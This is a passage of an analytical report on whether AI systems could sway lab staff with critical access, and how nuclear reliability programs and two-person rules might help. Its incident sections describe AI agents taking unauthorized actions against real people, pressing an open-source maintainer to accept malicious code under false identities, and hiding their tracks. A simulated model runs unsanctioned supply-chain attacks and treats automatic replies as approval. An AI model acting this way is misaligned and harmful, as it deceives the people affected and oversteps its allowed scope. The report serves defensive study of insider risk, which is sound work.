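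The most useful finding for people with critical access may be that participants could have doubts and still comply. A doubtful employee protects the company only if she can act on her doubt, such as by delaying the task or asking a colleague. The participants could do neither. They had no internet access, the instructions told them to consult the chatbot, and the laptop held nothing they cared about. These conditions probably made them more compliant than they would have been at work, where they could have called the help desk.

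The chatbot that had not been trained to make mistakes sometimes made them too. For example, it suggested that participants leave the screen unlocked for half an hour, and some of them complied.

With so few participants, the numbers are very rough. If 12 of 15 people follow at least some bad advice, the true share could be anywhere from about half to about 95 percent. It is also hard to say how many insecure choices participants would have made anyway, because no group received good advice throughout.

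### Does expertise protect people?

Levy and colleagues suggest that people with more expertise or firmer views may be harder to influence. The experiments offer modest support for this among ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. This compares the AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't directly show how much the AI moved well-informed people.

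Costello and colleagues looked for traits that made people easier to persuade in either direction. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Trust in AI and frequency of use mattered more. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. Staff at AI laboratories are highly educated and use AI constantly, which should make them harder to persuade than average. But an engineer whose AI assistant has caught several of her mistakes has good reason to trust it, and that trust may make her easier to persuade. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because few people in a general sample have worked with one system for months and relied on it in their jobs.

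Knowing a specific rule may protect people better than general knowledge. In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, most participants rejected advice to turn off the screen lock because they knew this was bad practice. More people were fooled by the wrong advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounded like extra caution and fitted what they already believed. Levy and colleagues similarly expect AI to be more persuasive on vague questions, such as which research method to use, than on concrete ones, such as whether a piece of code works as described. If they are right, an engineer with a written rule about where copies may go is harder to mislead than a research director who has to judge whether a safety program is promising.

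All this evidence is indirect, because Lit and colleagues deliberately excluded security professionals and neither of the two larger experiments tested people on decisions in their own line of work. Levy and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people seemed quite bad at detecting sabotaged research, even with help from a language model. But those studies concern hidden flaws in the work itself, and an engineer might spot a bad argument more easily than a bad line of code.

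### The Google engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient

Technical knowledge does not guarantee that a person will resist being swayed by AI. In 2021, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful language. His conversations with it turned to its rights and its supposed fear of being switched off, and he became convinced that it was sentient. He told managers, who rejected his claim, and he tried to find the chatbot a lawyer. In June 2022, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he published a transcript of the conversations. Google fired him the following month.

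Lemoine knew roughly how such systems work, and his job was to examine this one critically. He said he reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist, so his technical knowledge may have had little effect on it. No one has shown that LaMDA was given the task of persuading him, and it was much weaker than the models in the experiments above.

Like the sincerely convinced engineer, he acted in good faith, broke his employer's rules for what he saw as the chatbot's benefit, and hid so little that Google had plenty of warning. He released a record of conversations, which did far less damage than a copy of the model could have done. But many other employees had talked to LaMDA without reaching the same conclusion, and nobody knows how many had doubts they kept to themselves. The case shows that this can happen to a technically trained employee, but gives almost no information about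 how often.

### The maintainer who refused

The July 2026 incident is the best-documented attempt by an AI agent to talk a real gatekeeper into something harmful. According to AISI, the agents were working on a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

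Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, the one that pressed the open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, so they aren't 19 independent attempts at persuasion. The agent researched the project's maintainers before approaching them. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also contacted other people directly and tried to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious files.

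Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. An attacker that passes on what it has learned could do better with each attempt, and the formula for repeated attempts doesn't include this improvement.

Several features of the test encouraged this behavior. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet. In a number of runs, an error in the task also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

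The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can withstand sustained pressure from an AI agent using several false identities. It also shows the value of being used to refusing code from strangers. Open-source maintainers often receive such code and can turn it down without offending a colleague or missing a deadline, but an engineer who refuses her own company's trusted assistant may have to explain the delay to her manager.

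But one refusal is very weak evidence of how often such attempts would work. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That limit is 95 percent after one failure and about 26 percent after ten. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures with no successes. In this case even the single failure is hard to interpret, because the maintainer had Demir's warning. A member of the public had also opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment.

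The agent also had only a few days. Levy and colleagues compare the incident with the attack on xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, which was discovered in 2024. A human attacker first earned trust by making legitimate contributions, while false accounts pressed the maintainer to share control of the project. That attacker succeeded in getting malicious code into the software. The agent in July used some of the same methods without the long preparation, so its failure is weak evidence of how persuasive an assistant would be after six months of being useful.

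The incident is in one respect better evidence than most reports of attempted manipulation. Outsiders usually learn of an attempt because the target noticed it, so successful attempts tend to stay hidden. Here, AISI had records of what the agents did and reviewed all 122 runs, so it would probably have found a success too. AISI still says that several attempts came close to succeeding, since they were stopped by alert people and not by a technical barrier.

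### Willingness to deceive in simulations

An attack also requires an AI system that tries to manipulate someone. In September 2026, the institute tested how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do so in a similar cyber exercise. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so no real person or system was at risk. The testers again switched off the safeguards meant to block such behavior.

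Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. During these attacks, it created false identities to deceive developers and used them to dispute accurate security reviews. It still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

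GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent that asks before acting offers defenders little reassurance if it will accept almost any answer as a yes.

These figures measure what the model was willing to do, but not how easily it could deceive people, because the developers it deceived were also simulated. A language model playing a developer may be far more or less suspicious than a real developer. AISI also warns that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. A model might be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less willing if it suspects that its honesty is being tested.

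### What eight researchers expect

Because there is so little direct evidence, Levy and colleagues also asked for estimates from the eight researchers who had ranked their laboratory scenarios. All eight had studied the loss of control over AI or related fields such as cybersecurity, but only some had worked on persuasion. For each scenario, they estimated how much more likely a person would be to make the harmful decision with access to a misaligned AI than with one that wasn't misaligned. Levy and colleagues asked them to consider the present and the next two years, and to allow for the chance that the person never consults the AI.

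On average, they put the increase at about 20 to 30 percentage points, much higher than the invented chances in the table of list lengths, which went up to 1 percent. If each person on a list had a 25 percent chance of giving way, independently of the others, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one person on a list of just five would do so. At that rate, shortening the list from 5,000 names to 50 would make almost no difference, so a defender would have to make each person harder to sway or stop relying on any one person's judgment.

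There are two good reasons not to rely on this number. The participants chose from five ranges, the highest of which was "30+%", so someone who expected an increase of 35 points would have given the same answer as someone who expected 90. The researchers had also given them the results of Hackenburg and colleagues as background, so their estimates partly reflect the same persuasion experiments and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

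Estimates also varied widely around the average. For the scenario in which an engineer accepts a vulnerable code change, one participant put the increase below 5 points because automated monitors would catch the flaw anyway. Several others put it above 30, and one of them argued that engineers will trust coding assistants because the assistants are usually reliable. Participants may partly have been answering different questions. Those with low estimates tended to think about the obstacles an AI would have to overcome before it could make its case, while those with high estimates tended to assume that it had already overcome them. Participants also disagreed about persuasion itself, including how much an emotional bond with an AI would help it win someone over.

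### The missing experiment

The most useful evidence would come from testing people with critical access on the kinds of decisions they make at work. None of the experiments described here included laboratory staff or people with security clearances. Levy and colleagues write that researchers have acknowledged the threat but not yet studied it systematically. Levy and colleagues see experiments with human participants as the next step. A laboratory may have run such a trial on its own staff without publishing the results.

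They also propose an experiment in which each participant faces a decision with a known right answer that is too hard to work out alone in the time available, for example because there are too many relevant documents to read. Some participants get an AI that argues honestly for the right answer, and others get one that argues for a wrong answer. The researchers then compare how often each group decides wrongly and how suspicious it becomes. For matters of opinion, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, they would measure how far people move from their original position, and the experiment might have to run for weeks or months.

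Such trials would be difficult to run. Frontier laboratory employees are in high demand, so outside researchers would struggle to recruit them. Researchers would also find it hard to recreate the trust that builds up over months of working with an assistant. A long experiment in changing people's convictions raises ethical problems too, although the corrections that Costello and colleagues used suggest that researchers can undo at least some of the effect. A laboratory could recruit its own employees more easily, but they might wonder what the company would do with a record of who was persuaded.

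Even a reassuring result would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a laboratory tested 200 employees once each and none gave way, the chance of swaying each person could still be as high as 1.5 percent, by the same formula as for the maintainer. An attacker who made one attempt on each of 50 such people would then have up to a 53 percent chance of swaying at least one.

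## What do nuclear reliability programs do, and how well do they work?

No laboratory can yet measure the chance that a particular employee would give way to an AI system. Nuclear forces have long been similarly unable to measure the chance that a particular soldier would misuse a weapon, so they certify the people who work with the weapons and keep checking on them. In the United States, the Department of Defense does this through its Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and take apart the warheads, runs a separate Human Reliability Program.

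### One sergeant in the Personnel Reliability Program

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended in 2022, contains the current rules. They might apply, for example, to a sergeant who maintains nuclear cruise missiles at a bomber base.

Before anyone evaluates her, the department classifies her post by whether the person in it has access and technical knowledge. Access means the opportunity to tamper with a nuclear weapon, one of its critical components, or the materials that authenticate launch orders. A visitor has no access if certified people who would recognize a wrong act are watching. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to do something that could go unnoticed in normal operations and could disable the weapon or set it off without authorization. The sergeant has both, so her post is "critical". A crane operator who moves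 the missiles has access but not the knowledge, so his post is "controlled", as are many guards' posts. Cooks and clerks are outside the program. Commanders must keep the number of posts to the minimum the mission requires, and they review the list every year.

These definitions resemble two of the questions that identify critical access: whether someone can act alone and whether anyone would notice. The program also covers people who could impair parts of the command system that are nearly single points of failure. An AI laboratory could borrow this step with few changes.

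Next, a certifying official decides whether the sergeant is reliable enough. He must have enough personal contact with her to keep judging her work, and a more senior reviewing official has already screened him. For a critical post, she needs eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, normally based on an investigation that closed within the past five years. A medical officer reviews her health records and tells the certifying official about anything that could affect her suitability. The certifying official reads her personnel file, interviews her in person, and makes sure she takes a drug test. He looks for technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States, and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". If her investigation is still running, he can sometimes give her interim certification, but she may not then form a two-person team with someone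 else who has interim certification.

After certifying someone, the official has to keep observing her and consider her behavior both at work and off duty. She must report anything that might affect her own reliability or that of others in the program. An earlier version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006), described this as a responsibility 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Investigators recheck her background every five years. If her job takes her away from daily observation, the official has to make up for it, for instance with extra interviews, credit checks or drug tests.

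The manual groups possible concerns under nine headings: personal conduct, mental and personality disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. Under each heading, it gives examples of circumstances that make a concern more or less serious. The official weighs these circumstances in what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment".

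If the sergeant starts taking medication that makes her drowsy, the official can suspend her from nuclear duties without starting a process to expel her. The suspension can last up to three months at first, and he can extend it to a year. He must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete.

Decertification is more serious. The certifying official has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing. The reviewing official then examines the case and can ask her for an explanation. If he agrees, she loses her post and the decision goes on her permanent record. Decertification is mandatory in some cases, such as a severe substance use disorder, drug dealing or the loss of her security clearance. It is also mandatory if the certifying official has lost confidence in her, which gives one person's judgment a great deal of weight.

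How a service member can contest removal from a reliability program depends on her military branch. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, the Army and Navy let people respond to the removal notice in writing, the Navy also allows an appeal, and the Air Force only lets people ask a higher authority to reconsider. She can return to the program if the reason for her removal no longer exists and the head of her service approves.

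### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy created its program through a rule in the Federal Register (2004) and revised it in *Human Reliability Program* (2018). The program covers people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices and facilities.

Certification under the Department of Energy's program lasts only 12 months, and each renewal requires four reviews. A supervisor reports on the employee's work and any security concerns. A physician does a medical assessment, which includes an interview with a psychologist every year and a written psychological test at the start and every third year. A management official weighs these results and recommends a decision, and a security specialist reviews the employee's security file. Employees also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading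 of 0.02 or more is sent home and can't do the sensitive work for 24 hours.

A supervisor who has good reason to doubt an employee must immediately take her off these duties and keep her out of the work area, even under escort. The removal is a precaution and isn't in itself a reason to cut her pay. In 2018, after one contractor complained that the standard was too subjective, the department clarified that every removal must be based on a type of behavior or condition listed in the rule. If the department revokes an employee's certification, she can ask for reconsideration or a hearing, but applicants it turns down can't ask for either.

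Before managers add another type of position to the program, they must check whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary. If so, they must adopt those controls where practical. It would also be a good rule for an AI laboratory to remove access where possible before assessing anyone's character.

### Nuclear plants and the power grid

Civilian rules are lighter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power reactors, requires people with unescorted access to a plant to undergo background checks, a psychological assessment, drug and alcohol testing, and continuing observation of their behavior. The power grid's mandatory standard for staff with access to important control systems is much less demanding. It requires proof of identity, security training, and a check of seven years of criminal history that the company must repeat at least every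 seven years. It doesn't require a psychological assessment or anyone to watch for changes in behavior.

The commission is now loosening its security rules. It has cut the resources for some security inspections by more than half and has proposed a rule that would weaken requirements across the board, according to Edwin Lyman's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules. He doesn't discuss how the changes affect the screening of staff.

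Personnel reliability programs lack a realistic test like the one Lyman describes for plant guards. Mock attackers have raided nuclear plants for decades. By 1998, they had tested 57 plants, and 27 of them failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to melt the reactor core, even though the owners knew the tests were coming. In recent years, about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed each year. These figures give a regulator some idea of whether the guards can do their job. In April 2026, the commission decided to replace its own mock attacks with exercises that the plants conduct while its inspectors watch, which Lyman thinks will make it easier for plants to arrange a success. An AI laboratory that tests its own staff's resistance to persuasion would also be tempted to arrange a success.

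### What do the removals measure?

Personnel reliability programs mostly produce counts of the people they remove. The best-known public figures come from Herbert Abrams, a Stanford University physician who collected Defense Department records in the 1980s and wrote *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). He found that the government was removing about 5,000 people a year from nuclear weapons jobs for drug, alcohol, psychological and other problems (*Los Angeles Times*, *The Nation*, 1985). The program had roughly 100,000 members at the time, so about one in 20 lost certification each year. If everyone ran the same risk every year, about 19 percent would have lost it within four years.

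Abrams concluded that thousands of people with similar problems were probably still on duty at any given time. The Defense Department replied that it was satisfied with the program. A high number of removals fits both views, because it can mean either that officials are catching most people with problems or that many people have them.

It is even harder to say how much sabotage the removals prevented. Most people who use drugs or fall into debt would never have damaged a weapon. Suppose one in 10,000 of those removed would otherwise have committed a serious act of sabotage each year. Removing 5,000 people would then prevent one such act every two years. If the figure were one in a million, removing them would prevent one every 200 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and counting removals doesn't help, because the count would be the same in both cases.

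The number of removals also depends on how common the problems are. Abrams's later article, *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, cites surveys in which drug use in the US armed forces fell from 27 percent to about 14 percent by 1985, and then to 9 percent. That fall should reduce removals even if officials remain equally good at spotting drug users.

The Defense Department still collects these counts every year, although recent totals are much harder to find publicly. Its recommended form sorts removals by region, type of post and reason, but has no category for misuse of computer systems, which is one of the nine headings in the manual. A laboratory that copied the form would miss the kind of violation it should worry about most. ClearanceJobs reports that an Energy Department appeals office handled 96 personnel security cases in the 2017 fiscal year, including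 some from the Human Reliability Program. The main issues were dishonesty or unreliability, mental conditions, alcohol and illegal drugs. These figures cover only cases that went to a hearing.

No unauthorized use of an American nuclear weapon is publicly known, which is some evidence that the safeguards as a whole work. The reliability program's contribution is hard to separate from the rest, because guards, locks, codes and two-person teams also protected the weapons. The government has treated the program as one part of a larger system. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president from the Departments of Defense and Energy, covered personnel reliability alongside the safety, security and control of the weapons.

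Critics can also conclude too much from screening failures. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observed that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. These cases show that screening isn't enough on its own. They don't show that it's useless, because when an organization screens everyone, any insider who harms it will have passed, however many others the screening kept out.

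### Minot and Malmstrom

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, six of which carried nuclear warheads by mistake. Several people failed to make checks that would have revealed the error. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day. No one realized the warheads were gone for about 36 hours. The Air Force relieved several commanders, and 65 airmen lost their certification under the Personnel Reliability Program.

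The people at Minot held a false belief about what they were handling, and each assumed that someone else had checked. This could happen without anyone being drunk, disloyal or in debt. If an AI assistant deceives an engineer about a backup site, the engineer is in much the same position. The program had certified that people were fit to do the job, but that did not ensure they followed the procedure on a particular day. The 65 decertifications also show another problem with the statistics, because they came after the failure and did not prevent it.

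A cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana raises doubts about peer reporting. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers who controlled nuclear missiles there had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. By the end of the month, it had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crew. Investigators came across the cheating while looking into a separate drug case. Air Force leaders put much of the blame on a culture in which officers believed they needed perfect scores to get promoted, although a lower score was enough to pass.

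All these officers had a duty to report behavior that cast doubt on a colleague's reliability. Many must have known about the cheating but didn't report it, probably because it had become normal and speaking up would have exposed their friends or themselves. Peer reporting works best when one person's behavior stands out, and someone who ignores a security rule won't stand out if an AI assistant has gradually persuaded the whole team that the rule is pointless.

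The two cases show that certified people can make the same mistake or stay silent together, and the program gave little protection against either. Neither case involved an attempt to misuse a weapon, so they don't show that the program fails at its main task.

### The 2014 reviews

After Malmstrom and other scandals, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one internal and one led by two retired officers, General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey. The findings, which the Pentagon released in November 2014, included sharp criticism of how the services ran the reliability program. Commanders were supposed to judge whether their people were reliable, but staff spent a great deal of time checking medical and administrative records, partly to satisfy inspectors. People who had met the program's standards felt that their superiors didn't trust them. Such a program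 can also make people reluctant to see a doctor.

Two months later, the Department of Defense issued its new manual, which seems to respond to some of this. It calls the program "the commander's program" and forbids the services from adding their own requirements. It also allows them to write separate reliability rules for the guards, as long as those rules meet the department's basic standards. The department later gave its overall policy a broader name, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016).

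A laboratory should expect the same tendency. Managers who fear inspections will put their effort into completing files, because a complete file is easier to show an inspector than sound judgment.

### The program that biosecurity advisers rejected

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to several people in the United States, infecting twenty-two people, five of whom died. In 2008, the Justice Department announced that it had intended to charge a scientist at a federal laboratory, but he had taken his own life before it could. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to ensure that people working with the most dangerous pathogens are reliable. One option was a national program like the nuclear ones.

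NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against it. The board gave three main reasons:

- The government had already tightened the rules. Anyone with access to these pathogens had to pass a security check every five years, and the FBI had begun to compare names with its databases about every six months.
- There was too little evidence that the additional tests in a reliability program could identify people who posed a threat.
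- The program could do harm. Talented researchers might choose other fields or move their work abroad, which would weaken the country's defenses against disease. It might also isolate those who stayed, and the board thought that isolation could increase the risk of an insider attack.

The board also argued that pathogens differ from warheads. Most pathogens occur in nature, and a scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so keeping an inventory of them gives less protection. Nuclear weapons research was secret from the start, whereas much work on pathogens takes place at universities that are used to sharing their results.

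The board recommended improving the existing security checks, removing less dangerous pathogens from the list or regulating them more lightly, and encouraging a culture in which researchers take responsibility for security. Many of the people it consulted considered such a culture the best defense. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* summarizes a later report, in which the board discussed video monitoring and the two-person rule as measures that individual laboratories might find useful.

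Fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the federal security check, which mainly looked for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction or suspected links to terrorism. Few people who apply for a laboratory job would have these anyway, so the low failure rate is weak support for the board's view that institutions were already keeping unsuitable people out. We can learn little about safety from either a low failure rate or a high number of removals.

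The government later went further than the board had advised. Rules issued in 2012 require institutions that hold the most dangerous pathogens to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. But each institution designs its own assessment, so this still falls short of a national program.

AI laboratories resemble the universities in that their staff can easily find other jobs and a stolen copy of a model's weights can multiply as easily as bacteria. They resemble weapons plants in that the weights of an unreleased model, unlike bacteria, can't be collected from nature, so protecting the people with access to them closes off more of the routes to getting them. The board's concern about driving people away probably applies to most researchers at a laboratory. It is less persuasive for the few who can copy the weights on their own, because a program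 for 50 people would leave almost everyone else's working life unchanged.

### Would these programs catch someone whom an AI has misled?

Reliability programs look for people who are impaired, open to coercion or disloyal. A healthy, loyal engineer could pass every test on the day she approves a dangerous copy. The table gives a rough assessment of what each program element might detect if an assistant had deceived her about the facts or convinced her that making the copy was right.

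| Element | If she is deceived | If she is convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Nothing | Nothing, if her views changed after she was hired |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medical and psychological review | Nothing | Possibly a change in outlook, if someone asks |
| Observation by colleagues | A strange request, if she mentions it | Changing views, if she voices them |
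| Self-reporting | Doubts about the request, if she has any | Little, because she doesn't see a problem |

Observation and self-reporting are the most promising elements, but both need changes. The Department of Energy tells its staff to report out-of-character behavior, significant changes in behavior, and violations of security procedures. These signs could reveal a gradual change of conviction. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient, told his managers, so they could act. But a deceived engineer may behave as usual. Her colleagues would have to notice the assistant's requests to her, which neither program tells them to look for.

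Self-reporting could work better than the table suggests. In the experiment by Lit and colleagues, several participants doubted the chatbot's security advice but followed it anyway. If they had been required to report their doubts, someone else might have had the chance to stop them. People in the nuclear programs are asked to report drinking, debts and illness, so a laboratory would have to add events such as an AI assistant urging someone to skip a check.

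Annual interviews are also too infrequent to reliably catch a manipulation attempt that lasts days. If an AI assistant tries to manipulate an engineer for two weeks at a random time of year, there is only about a 4 percent chance that her interview falls within those two weeks. An interview could detect a slow change in her over many months, but only if the interviewer asks about her work with AI and can recognize a worrying answer.

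The manual's rules also tend to be lenient toward the mistakes that a deceived employee would make. For security violations, the Department of Defense tells officials to consider whether the person acted inadvertently or lacked proper training. For misuse of computer systems, it counts in an employee's favor if she didn't mean to do it and quickly tried to correct it. This leniency is reasonable when judging whether she will be reliable in the future, because an honest mistake is weak evidence of that. But a persuader could carry out an entire attack through honest mistakes, which the program treats as a reason to worry less.

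Suspension may be the most useful practice to borrow. Both programs can take someone off sensitive work before anyone has proved anything, and return her to it later. If a colleague thinks an AI assistant may have misled the engineer, the laboratory could suspend her right to approve copies for a few days while another person checks the facts. She would keep her job and her pay, and nobody would have to accuse her of disloyalty. The suspension would help only if it came before the approval and the person checking the facts didn't rely on the same assistant.

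### What would a test of susceptibility need?

A laboratory might want to add a tenth heading, susceptibility to AI influence. The test should include both sound and misleading advice from an AI assistant and measure how well an engineer tells them apart, because an engineer who rejects all of it shouldn't get a good score.

The test would also have to be long. Suppose each candidate receives 20 misleading recommendations and fails if she accepts any of them. Someone who accepts 5 percent of such recommendations would still have about a 36 percent chance of passing, and someone who accepts only 1 percent would have about an 18 percent chance of failing. More recommendations would help, but people who know they are being tested will be more suspicious than they are during a busy workday.

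Questionnaires would be cheaper, but they have little to measure. The traits that mattered most in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, trust in AI and frequent use of it, would have opposite effects on the score of an engineer who relies on her AI assistant all day. These findings also describe average differences among ordinary Americans, which can't support a decision about one employee's career.

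A score would then have to predict what people do at work. Nuclear programs can hardly check whether their tests do, because sabotage is too rare to compare with test results. A laboratory could check by sending mock requests during normal work, much as mock attackers test the guards at a nuclear plant, and seeing whether low scorers approve more of the bad ones. It would have to repeat the comparison as models improve, since someone who resists this year's assistant may not resist next year's. Until someone has made this comparison, NSABB's objection to the extra tests in a reliability program applies even more strongly to a test of susceptibility to AI.

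The laboratory should also keep people's opinions out of the score. The nuclear programs can demand a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty because someone who objects to the weapons can work elsewhere. A similar demand at an AI company could exclude people who think that AI systems may deserve moral consideration or that the company's safety rules are too weak. Some of them will have good reasons, and they will stop telling their colleagues what they think if they expect to lose their access for it.

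## Does a two-person rule hold when the same AI speaks to both people?

If a laboratory can't tell which employees an AI system could sway, it can at least require two people to approve critical actions. Under this two-person rule, the security engineer would need a colleague's agreement before anyone could copy the model's weights, so an assistant that had convinced her would still have to convince the colleague.

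Much of a two-person rule's protection against a human saboteur comes from the risk of recruiting an accomplice. An engineer who has taken a bribe must approach a colleague, who may report her. An AI assistant that advises the whole team runs much less risk of exposure, because giving two people the same advice is part of its normal work.

### Two people at a nuclear weapon

The current US Air Force instruction (2020) applies the two-person rule in "no-lone zones", areas around nuclear weapons and their critical components where nobody may work alone. A team consists of at least two people authorized by the commander. Each must hold a reliability certification, have passed the safety training, know the task's safety requirements, and be assigned to perform the task. Each must also be able to promptly detect a wrong act by another member, and anyone who sees one must act immediately to stop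 it.

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon if they could tamper with it. Others must report a violation even if the person touched nothing. A technician may still go to the lavatory unwatched if she can't reach the weapon from there.

Equipment enforces part of the rule. In missile silos, a launch requires turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. During some maintenance at launch centers, one qualified person may watch a door alone, but two combination locks must secure the entrance and nobody on the team may know both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also puts a numbered seal on the door. The team checks the number with someone at another site when applying the seal and again when breaking it, and no spare seals may stay at the launch center.

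The Air Force allows deviations from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but exercises don't count as emergencies. Because a single-seat aircraft can't carry a second person, the rules only forbid a pilot with interim certification from flying one with nuclear weapons aboard. The two-person rule also doesn't cover decisions that one leader makes alone, such as a president's order to launch.

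In the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the purpose was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" commit a wrong act. In the current instruction, which replaced it, the purpose is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, which is more modest and probably more realistic.

The rule suits this work because a wrong act is usually visible. The team follows a written procedure, so a technician's partner can see her reach for the wrong connector. But copying a model's weights to an unsafe site looks exactly like copying them to a safe one. The engineer's colleague could watch her type the whole command and still not know who owns the backup site. Unless he has his own way to find out, he can't detect the wrong act, and the laboratory doesn't have a two-person rule in the Air Force's sense.

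### Dual control in banks

Banks have a similar practice called dual control. Two employees may each know half of a vault's combination, or one may enter a large payment that another has to release. Small payments often need only one person, because having a second person check each one would cost more than the mistakes. Releasing a payment is more like the engineer's approval than weapons maintenance is, because the checker sees only a record on a screen.

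Several people can approve the same mistake if they share a false belief, as happened at Citibank in August 2020. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. One contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. According to a federal judge's ruling the following year, all three believed that ticking one box in the software would keep the larger sum inside the bank, when they needed to tick three. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years and an appeal to establish its right to the money.

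This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The three people weren't careless in any obvious way, and a fourth who believed the same thing about the software would have approved the payment too. An assistant that tells both approvers the company owns the backup site puts them in the same position.

### Approvals at AI laboratories

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its announcement lists more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to model weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so stealing such large files would take a long time.

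These controls mainly target outside attackers. About a week before the announcement, Anthropic had revised its safety policy so that the standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, including people who already have persistent access to systems that process the weights. An engineer persuaded by an AI may well belong to that group. Two-party authorization could still stop her, but the company had not committed to a standard that required it to do so.

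The announcement covers access to weights but doesn't promise a second person for decisions that harm by omission, such as dismissing a security alert. An attacker who can't get a copy of the weights approved may find it easier to get an analyst to ignore signs of an unapproved copy. Levy and colleagues want several approvers for a list of actions that goes beyond transfers of weights, and that list should also include dismissing serious alerts.

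A laboratory also has to decide whether an AI agent counts as one of the two people. If an agent prepares a request or writes a code change and one engineer approves it, the approval log may show two parties, but only one human has judged it. An agent can also supply the second party itself, as one did in July 2026 when it endorsed its own malicious code from a second false account. A two-person rule should therefore require two humans whose identities the system has checked, in addition to any AI.

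### The arithmetic of two people

Suppose an AI system has a chance *p* of swaying each of two approvers. If their decisions are independent, it sways both with probability *p*². At *p* = 1 percent, that is 1 in 10,000, so the rule looks very strong.

The decisions are rarely independent. Let *r* be their correlation, which is 0 if one person's decision gives no information about the other's and 1 if they always decide alike. Once the first person has given way, the second person's chance of doing so rises from *p* to *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *p* gives the chance that both give way:

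*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 1 percent and *r* only 0.1, the result is about 11 in 10,000, which makes the failure about eleven times as likely as it would be with no correlation.

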